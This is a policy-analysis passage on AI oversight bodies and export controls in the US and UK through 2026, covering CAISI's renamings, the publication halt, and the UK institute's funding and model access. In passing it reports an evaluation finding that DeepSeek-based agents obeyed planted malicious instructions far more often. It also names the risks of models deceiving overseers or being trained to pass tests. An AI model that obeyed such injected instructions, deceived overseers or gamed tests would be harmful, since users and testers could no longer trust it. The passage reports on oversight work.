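None of this changed the Export Control Reform Act, which, unlike most of the Defense Production Act, has no expiry date. Trump's officials have used it both to loosen and to tighten controls. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption against licensing exports of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the bureau now reviews such exports case by case if they meet certain conditions, including independent testing in the United States.

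The rule of 19 November 2026 instead tightened controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. The new rule narrowed that position considerably, and BIS issued it without a new law or prior public comment.

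Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the new control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The White House earlier equated 26.9 million units with 1,700 chips, or about 15,800 units per chip, so the threshold is roughly 760 such chips. The requirement can also apply later, if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers starts serving these companies above the threshold.

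BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule: an exemption for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of a provision on foreign-made products that depend on US technology. It dropped the export control on model weights, and the current controls apply to chips and the people who use them. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule, so the bureau did not make these choices alone. The statute has now supported AI controls under presidents of both parties.

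Exporters can sell to US-based companies in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if they report the transactions. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

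## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test advanced models. The institute had no statute of its own but outlasted Biden's presidency, whereas officials never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which had full legal force. In June 2025 Trump's officials renamed the institute and partly changed its task instead of closing it, and it kept publishing test results for almost another year. The bigger disruptions came in 2026, when it lost two directors in three months and the administration told it to stop publishing.

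### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency, and cited no statute. The institute was to develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks, and work with companies, academics, civil society and similar institutes in allied countries.

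The Commerce Department decided to create the institute to help with jobs that Biden's order had given it, such as writing guidance on red-team tests. The order itself did not mention the institute. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director, traced it to "the direction of President Biden", while NIST later wrote only that the institute's creation had followed the order.

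Congress then funded the institute without establishing it. The spending law for fiscal year 2024, which ran to September 2024, included "up to $10 million" for it, according to an announcement by Senate Democrats. That wording set no minimum, so the department could have spent less. *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from Sen. Todd Young's office, lists two Republican and two Democratic senators who welcomed the money.

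The $10 million was also a small sum for the job. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, it pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. For the following year, NIST requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The Federation of American Scientists published a letter supporting that request (FAS, 2024).

The institute could not require companies to give it access to their models. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute would test the models and suggest safety improvements,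 working closely with its British counterpart.

NIST did not promise in its announcement to make any results public, but in late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The reports covered biological and cyber abilities, among others. They started a public series that depended entirely on the goodwill of the companies and the department.

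### Why the revocation did not abolish it

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the Commerce Department lost the tasks the institute was meant to help with. The institute remained, because the order had not created it. At the end of Trump's first term, Congress had also spelled out NIST's statutory mandate to do AI research and develop voluntary standards. The revocation did not affect that mandate or the institute's funding. Trump's second AI order, three days later, gave the incoming commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, grounds to review the institute but no specific instruction to close it.

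The institute did lose people. Kelly left in early February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss several hundred recent hires, which was bound to include many of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. NIST seems to have dismissed far fewer in the end, and it is unclear how many of them worked at the institute.

NIST was short of permanent leaders too. In June 2025 its acting director, Burkhardt, gave the agency's advisory committee a list of seven leadership changes, six of which were acting appointments (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

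### The statement of 3 June 2025

On 3 June 2025, 134 days into the new term, Lutnick announced in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The duties listed in the release were less of a break with the past than this language suggested.

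| | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust" | Be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks to test for | Emerging risks and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, from August 2024 | Voluntary |
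| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Partners | Companies, academics, civil society, agencies | Companies, outside evaluators, agencies including defence and intelligence |
| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Assess their capabilities, their spread, and any backdoors or foreign influence |
| Other governments | Align work with allies | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology |

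Lutnick had CAISI continue AISI's testing of American models for biological and cyber abilities, the subjects most relevant to large-scale misuse. He also kept the voluntary agreements that gave testers access to unreleased models.

The word "demonstrable" narrows the range of risks, though how much depends on who applies it. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by letting it look for some. It is harder to demonstrate that a model would deceive its overseers in a situation that has not yet arisen, and Lutnick's examples, unlike Biden's order, do not include that risk. Lutnick asked the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, though it could still test American models for the same thing under its general task of evaluating capabilities that threaten national security.

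The centre's list no longer included authenticating content. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 Kelly described watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real, as a focus of the institute. The administration later asked NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline, but did not give that task to CAISI.

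Opposing foreign regulation is the new duty that fits least well with testing. An office that measures how dangerous American models are, and also argues abroad that rules for them are unnecessary, has a reason to prefer reassuring results. AISI did not have this conflict of interest, though its successor may never act on it.

### More tasks on the same budget

Seven weeks later, the White House gave CAISI more to do. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary of the plan of 23 July 2025, lists tasks for the centre in all three of its parts. With other agencies, CAISI was to:

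- evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks, together with their developers
- assess vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the US economy, including critical infrastructure
- check whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship
- collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- help write security standards for AI data centres and plan responses to AI incidents
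- hold meetings twice a year where agencies and researchers could share evaluation methods.

This list suggests that the administration found the centre useful, since officials would hardly have given so much work to an office they meant to let lapse. But the centre's funding did not grow with its workload.

For fiscal year 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A House subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed an increase. The final agreement, which Federal Budget IQ summarised in January 2026, gave NIST $1.85 billion, about 27% more than the year before. It set aside at least $55 million for the agency's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI, the same maximum as two years earlier, with no guaranteed minimum for the centre.

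The centre's most prominent reports under its new name were about Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. The centre found that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted for them to find. A report on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed on 1 May 2026.

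### A new name or a new purpose?

Some observers thought little had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson took the focus on model evaluation and security flaws as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible. The group also pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating AI had begun under Trump's first administration.

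Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the renaming marked a shift from a vision of AI governance centered on reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

The budget supports Carson, because the spending ceiling was the same before and after. If the administration had wanted to end the testing quietly, it could have spent less than the ceiling allowed or asked Congress to drop the item. The staffing evidence is weaker, because Kelly's departure and the threatened dismissals came months before the statement and so reflect the change of president more than the change of mandate. The centre also stayed inside NIST and kept its agreements.

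The published test reports give Carvao's argument more support. AISI's main reports had covered two American models that millions of people used. After the renaming, the reports that drew attention covered Chinese competitors. The later reports were useful to any business thinking of using DeepSeek, but they also served the administration's aim of promoting American technology abroad. The centre could still report problems in American models to their developers in private, which may be enough to get the problems fixed, but private reporting does much less to show the public whether standards are slipping.

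Both readings are partly right. Until the spring of 2026 the centre did similar work on a similar budget, but its public output had come to focus more on foreign models.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, adds that the White House had only just realised Burns had worked there.

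Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that the Commerce Department selected another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The accounts differ on who made the decision and perhaps on whether Burns had properly taken up the post. No statute set qualifications for the job, a term of office or grounds for dismissal, so under either account the officials did not have to justify their decision.

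The dispute also shows how hard the post is to fill. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them, and having worked at one counted against Burns. Fall, by contrast, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026 after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NDTV noted that the administration had not given a reason. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

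### The halt in publications

Between those two departures, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026. Hsiao (2026) summarised the report the next day in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order on AI security that gave the job of measuring models' cyber abilities to a classified process under the Treasury and two security agencies.

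The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an unsigned news tracker, names Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the halt. It reports that companies would still submit models for review, but the results would largely stay secret. The tracker counts more than 40 published evaluations, which seems high and may include tests the centre never released.

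Republican senator Ted Budd objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June (Sen. Budd's office, 2026), he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the security agencies' new role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, with a copy to Lutnick, whose department includes the centre.

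*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, says that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Budd had sent his letter before that. By August, OpenAI, whose models the centre tested, had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. Attackers can learn which model to use from a report that it can break into a certain kind of network, and developers can use details of a test to train a model to pass it. These reasons apply much less to DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models and run the same tests, so a government report on their flaws reveals little. A rule that withheld dangerous details and allowed summaries would have addressed most of the security concern. The British institute's public figures on cyber tasks show that a government can release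 trends without the methods behind them.

The public series of test results appears to end with the report of 1 May 2026, though officials still have an unbroken series if the centre kept testing.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The next day NIST edited its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October news agencies were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

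The second renaming, to CAISSI, seems to have changed only the name. Lutnick had published a new list of duties with the first new name in 2025, but no new list appears to have accompanied this one. The title kept "standards" and "innovation", and "safety" had been absent since June 2025.

That October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, described a more consequential change. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre in about April, according to the same report.

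That date helps explain the events of the summer. If Kratsios and Cairncross accepted the invitation, they had a say in running the centre when the publications stopped and when Fall left, which would also explain why Budd wrote to them.

On 8 November the Associated Press added that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The centre's staff still formally answer to Raman, and Raman to Lutnick. But with an informal reporting line, someone at the White House may see a result first and decide what happens to it, and no published document would show who made the decision.

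Cairncross left his post as White House cyber director on 19 November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) collects conflicting accounts of the departure, from an amicable exit to a dismissal over weak cyber credentials. It is unclear whether Davies also took over his role in helping to manage CAISSI, whose own leader is serving in an acting capacity.

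### How independent was the centre?

In American usage, an independent agency normally sits outside the cabinet departments, and Congress has often given its leaders fixed terms and some protection from dismissal. CAISI sits inside NIST, as Lutnick's 2025 statement confirmed, and its director had no such protection. The Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which is misleading if it suggests legal independence.

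The centre had some distance from politics. NIST is a technical agency that does not regulate the companies it works with, and NIST's director and the commerce secretary stood between the centre and the president. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that without this distance, officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology.

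Others expect the centre to gain from the move. A small office three levels below the president can easily be ignored, however good its tests are. White House officials decide how to respond to a dangerous new model, so testers who work there could influence the decision before it is made. More prominence might also bring more money. The Associated Press notes that the centre's $10 million a year is about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

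So far the evidence supports the critics, though it covers only a few months. The White House connection apparently dates from April, and by November the centre's allocation was still $10 million and it had no permanent director. The next spending law will be a fairer test. Moving three senior people out of such a small organisation could weaken the part that remains at NIST, unless someone replaces them.

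The clearest evidence is that the centre used to publish its evaluations and now keeps them secret. An official it now reports to reportedly took part in that decision. This does not prove that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders can no longer check, which is a loss even if every official involved acts honestly.

Evidence about the centre's influence is missing, and the public would probably not know if its tests had persuaded the White House to delay a release or demand a fix. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but referred to its new AI task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

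### Existence, mandate, means and output

| | After the change of president, 2025 | Later under the same president, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Survived the revocation of Biden's order; renamed CAISI | Renamed CAISSI; still part of NIST |
| Mandate | Kept cyber, biological and chemical tests; gained foreign models and opposition to foreign rules; lost content authentication | No new published list of duties; White House officials reportedly given a management role |
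| Means | First director left; some staff at risk; budget ceiling unchanged | Two directors left; acting head since July; budget ceiling unchanged |
| Output | Reports continued, with more attention to Chinese models | Publication halted by June |

The change of president explains the first renaming and the shift in mandate, but not the loss of public output. That loss came almost 17 months into the term, after the same administration had praised the centre's work and added to it. The growing power of the models seems to have triggered it by making test results more sensitive.

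A statute that only established the centre would not have prevented any of this. Preventing the halt would have required a statutory duty to publish, perhaps with an exception for classified details. Members of Congress have introduced bills to put the centre into law, and their provisions on publication may matter more than those creating the centre.

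## The UK institute under two governments

The British institute that tests advanced AI models has no statutory basis either. Ministers kept it and gave it more to do when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, and again when one Labour prime minister succeeded another. Its weak point has been access to the models, which developers grant voluntarily and which the White House interrupted in September 2026.

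### From a taskforce to a directorate

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to spend on general-purpose AI models and their safety. Ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair in June and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, they turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. None of these steps needed an Act of Parliament.

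In the founding paper, the government told the institute to test advanced models, do safety research and share what it learned. It also said that the institute was not a regulator. Ministers promised to maintain its funding for the rest of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money, but the promise did not bind their successors.

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is a division of a ministry, staffed by civil servants and with no legal identity of its own, so ministers control it as they do any unit not established by an Act of Parliament. Parliament did establish Ofcom, the communications regulator, by an Act, and gave it duties that a minister cannot simply cancel. The institute's scientists seem to have had considerable freedom in how they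 test models, but only because successive ministers have allowed it.

Labour won the election of 4 July 2024 and kept the institute, its chair and its main task. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that nobody had budgeted for them. This willingness to drop Conservative AI plans suggests that ministers kept the institute deliberately. They also promised to go further than the Conservatives by writing binding rules for the most powerful models.

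### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Kyle said that its work "won't change".

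Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He said that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination by AI systems. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let others download them. He wrote that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A written statement of the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), went further and presented the new name as a better match for the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

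Kyle described the mandate as unchanged while removing something from it. The founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms the institute would investigate. It is harder to judge how much work the change ended. The institute's best-known tests had concerned biological and cyber abilities from early on, as in the joint reports it published with its American counterpart in late 2024.

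The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out. Kyle answered that other parts of his department were dealing with it, which is only partly convincing. Funding companies to develop remedies for discrimination is useful, but it does not measure how biased the newest frontier models are.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would examine the use of frontier models in defence, where an adversary might exploit a model's flaws or extract sensitive data from it. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted the evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

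The press release gave her some grounds for concern, because it showed that the same ministry was promoting Anthropic's products and testing them for danger. In it the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with the institute.

Kyle did not answer this objection directly, but he told Parliament that the institute's work was based on its partnerships with developers, which made the tests possible. This was a fair point, because an institute that cannot demand access to a model has to stay on good terms with the company that owns it. The insulation Khlaaf asked for would be much easier to achieve if Parliament gave the testers a right of access to models.

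### Testing the claim of a retreat

Some observers read the new name as a retreat from safety, perhaps to please Washington. The timing encouraged this reading, because three days earlier Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. A government giving up on the wider dangers of AI would probably cut the institute's budget and staff, or end its work on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

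The institute's funding held up. In 2025 the institute put it at £66 million a year. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said the latest Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The office did not give the institute's share, which could be small, so these sums are weak evidence about the institute's own funding.

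Shortly before the 2024 election, the institute had roughly 30 technical researchers. In October 2026, the AI minister told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

The institute also expanded its work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen about 60 projects. This suggests the institute had not turned away from long-term safety, since alignment research has little to do with fraud or other ordinary crime. But Anthropic and OpenAI were among the fund's backers, which strengthens Khlaaf's concern about independence.

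The AI Security Institute has also kept publishing. In one recent study, it compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Like the doubling time for cyber tasks, this result depends on repeated measurement. The institute also published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, so it kept studying some of AI's effects on society after it dropped bias.

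The clearest evidence that the institute still worked on loss of control, and had not retreated to crime and cybersecurity, is a letter to the prime minister that it published on 30 November 2026. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

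This record does not support the charge of a general retreat. The narrower complaint about bias is still valid, and nothing published since February 2025 suggests that ministers have returned bias to the institute's remit.

### When companies withheld their models

The institute relies on developers to let it test models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its newest model, Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It is unclear whether the company acted on its own initiative.

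The refusal two weeks later had a political cause. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again share models early without conflict with the administration. The story also ran abroad in The Straits Times, as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

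The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute had kept its pre-release access, after weeks of talks with the companies and the US government. He said testing of the newest models was under way but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear how quickly testing resumed with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), told a Commons committee that the company greatly valued its work with the institute on the safety and security of its models.

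The hold lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. Among other changes, they want it to rely less on pre-release tests and do more to help British firms that check AI systems. Developers often give outside testers only a few weeks with a model before release, so a 17-day hold can make the institute miss a whole evaluation.

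A British statute might have been of limited help. Parliament can require a company to hand over a model as a condition of doing business in Britain, but if the US government asks the same company to wait, the company cannot satisfy both governments. It could avoid the conflict by releasing the model later in Britain than elsewhere. A legal duty would still have made a difference in the case of Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic was acting without pressure from the US government.

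### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the Labour government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Its list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

That November, Kyle said he would legislate within the next year. He planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. This was the closest the government came to offering the institute a statutory footing. The year passed without a bill, and the government appears never to have published the consultation that was supposed to come before it.

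The Guardian reported that by June 2025 Kyle had decided to wait for the next session of Parliament and prepare a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. He left the department in a reshuffle that September, and Liz Kendall took over. The next session opened in 2026 with another King's Speech, but no frontier AI bill followed.

Narayan gave his reasons at Labour's conference in autumn 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit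 from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also does not address the purpose of the original promise, because companies train most frontier models abroad and then sell them in Britain, and copyright law gives the institute no right to test them.

Ministers soon sounded more ready to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He proposed strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, but did not revive the AI bill. The cyber bill tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan wanted to look at how organisations could report near misses, in which an AI system almost caused harm.

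The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that under the amendment, an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relies on its model. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it test its own models, and penalise it if it refused.

Smith accepts that governments have a role in managing AI risks but objects to ministers introducing a far-reaching power at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it. Smith also fears that regulation will slow access to models Britain needs for cyber defence, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The complaint about scrutiny is strong.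 Ministers would have to consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject such legislation, not amend it. The 7% figure does not show how many of the delays regulation caused or how long they lasted.

Even if it becomes law, the amendment would deliver only part of what Labour promised in 2024. It would apply to a developer because an essential service uses its model, whereas the manifesto proposal would have covered the most powerful models regardless of who used them. Ministers have not said the amendment would establish the institute as a legal body. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and on 30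 November the government was still planning to add another amendment. At the start of December 2026, the institute had no statutory basis.

### What Burnham's arrival changed

When Burnham closed the science department in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that members of the Lords used an urgent question that month to press the government on its AI funding and strategy. The transfer seems to have disrupted the testing so little that the institute's website still placed it in the old department in late November.

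Narayan had already been AI minister under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Burnham kept him in the job and gave him a seat at the cabinet table (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He also gave the institute work on international technical standards, and it is helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Burnham has since set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

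Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She gave up the posts in the same weeks as the dispute over access, but nothing suggests a connection.

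Moving closer to the head of government has so far made the British institute more visible. Critics feared the opposite effect in the United States, where publication stopped after White House officials gained a say over the American centre. But the British institute published its November letter because Burnham asked it to, on the day he called for an international agreement on AI, and the letter supported his case. A prime minister can also ask the institute to keep a warning private, and the arrangement has not yet been tested by a result that embarrasses the government.

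| | After the change of party, 2024–2025 | After the change of prime minister, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Kept without an Act; new name in February 2025 | Moved to the Cabinet Office; still no Act |
| Mandate | Gained criminal misuse; bias and free speech placed outside its focus | Gained work on international standards and on incidents involving AI agents |
| Means | About £66 million a year; growing staff | More than 100 technical specialists; chief technology officer stepped back; share of new money unknown |
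| Output | Regular evaluations; new alignment fund | Evaluations continue; access to some models interrupted for 17 days |

### Why it fared better than the American centre

Much of the difference in what the two bodies can do comes from money. With £66 million a year, the institute can test several kinds of risk at once and repeat the tests on each new model, which is much harder for the American centre on about an eighth of that budget. But the size of the budget does not explain why Labour and then Burnham kept funding the institute, and a large budget can make a body more tempting to cut, as happened with the supercomputer in Edinburgh.

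Hiring matters too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. British ministers have also been more relaxed than American officials about past jobs at AI companies. Leung had worked at OpenAI before she joined, while in Washington a past job at Anthropic was reportedly one reason Collin Burns lost the directorship of the American centre. Still, skilled people tend to join and stay where they expect the work to last, so good recruitment is partly a result of political support.

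Company access is the weakest of the possible explanations for why the two governments treated their testers differently. Both bodies relied on voluntary agreements with largely the same developers, and in 2026 the British one lost access for a time. Early access still mattered to the British institute, which could not otherwise have produced many of the public results that helped persuade ministers of its value.

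The evidence best supports cross-party backing as the explanation for the institute's survival. Sunak founded the institute and made it a showpiece of his summit, Labour kept it and enlarged its staff, and Burnham has put it near the centre of his foreign policy on AI. Hogarth, whom the Conservatives appointed, was still its chair when Labour renamed it. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter to Burnham, had been Sunak's AI adviser. Neither party treated the institute as the other's project, and no incoming government had campaigned against the policy that produced it, whereas Trump had campaigned against Biden's executive order.

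The British case is also limited as evidence, because no government since 2023 has wanted to close the institute. Its record shows only that a body without a statute can do well under governments that support it.

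## The voluntary US arrangements of 2026

In 2026, more than a year after revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration began building its own oversight of advanced AI, again without a statute. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to some of their models. On 29 September he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Neither document requires companies to do anything, though officials have used other powers to keep models off the market.

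### The change of course

In early May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The day before, news reports had said the administration was considering "pre-clearance", under which the government would approve new models before release.

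The voluntary arrangements came about because AI models were getting better at breaking into computer systems, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic was already limiting its Mythos model to selected partners such as banks and large technology companies.

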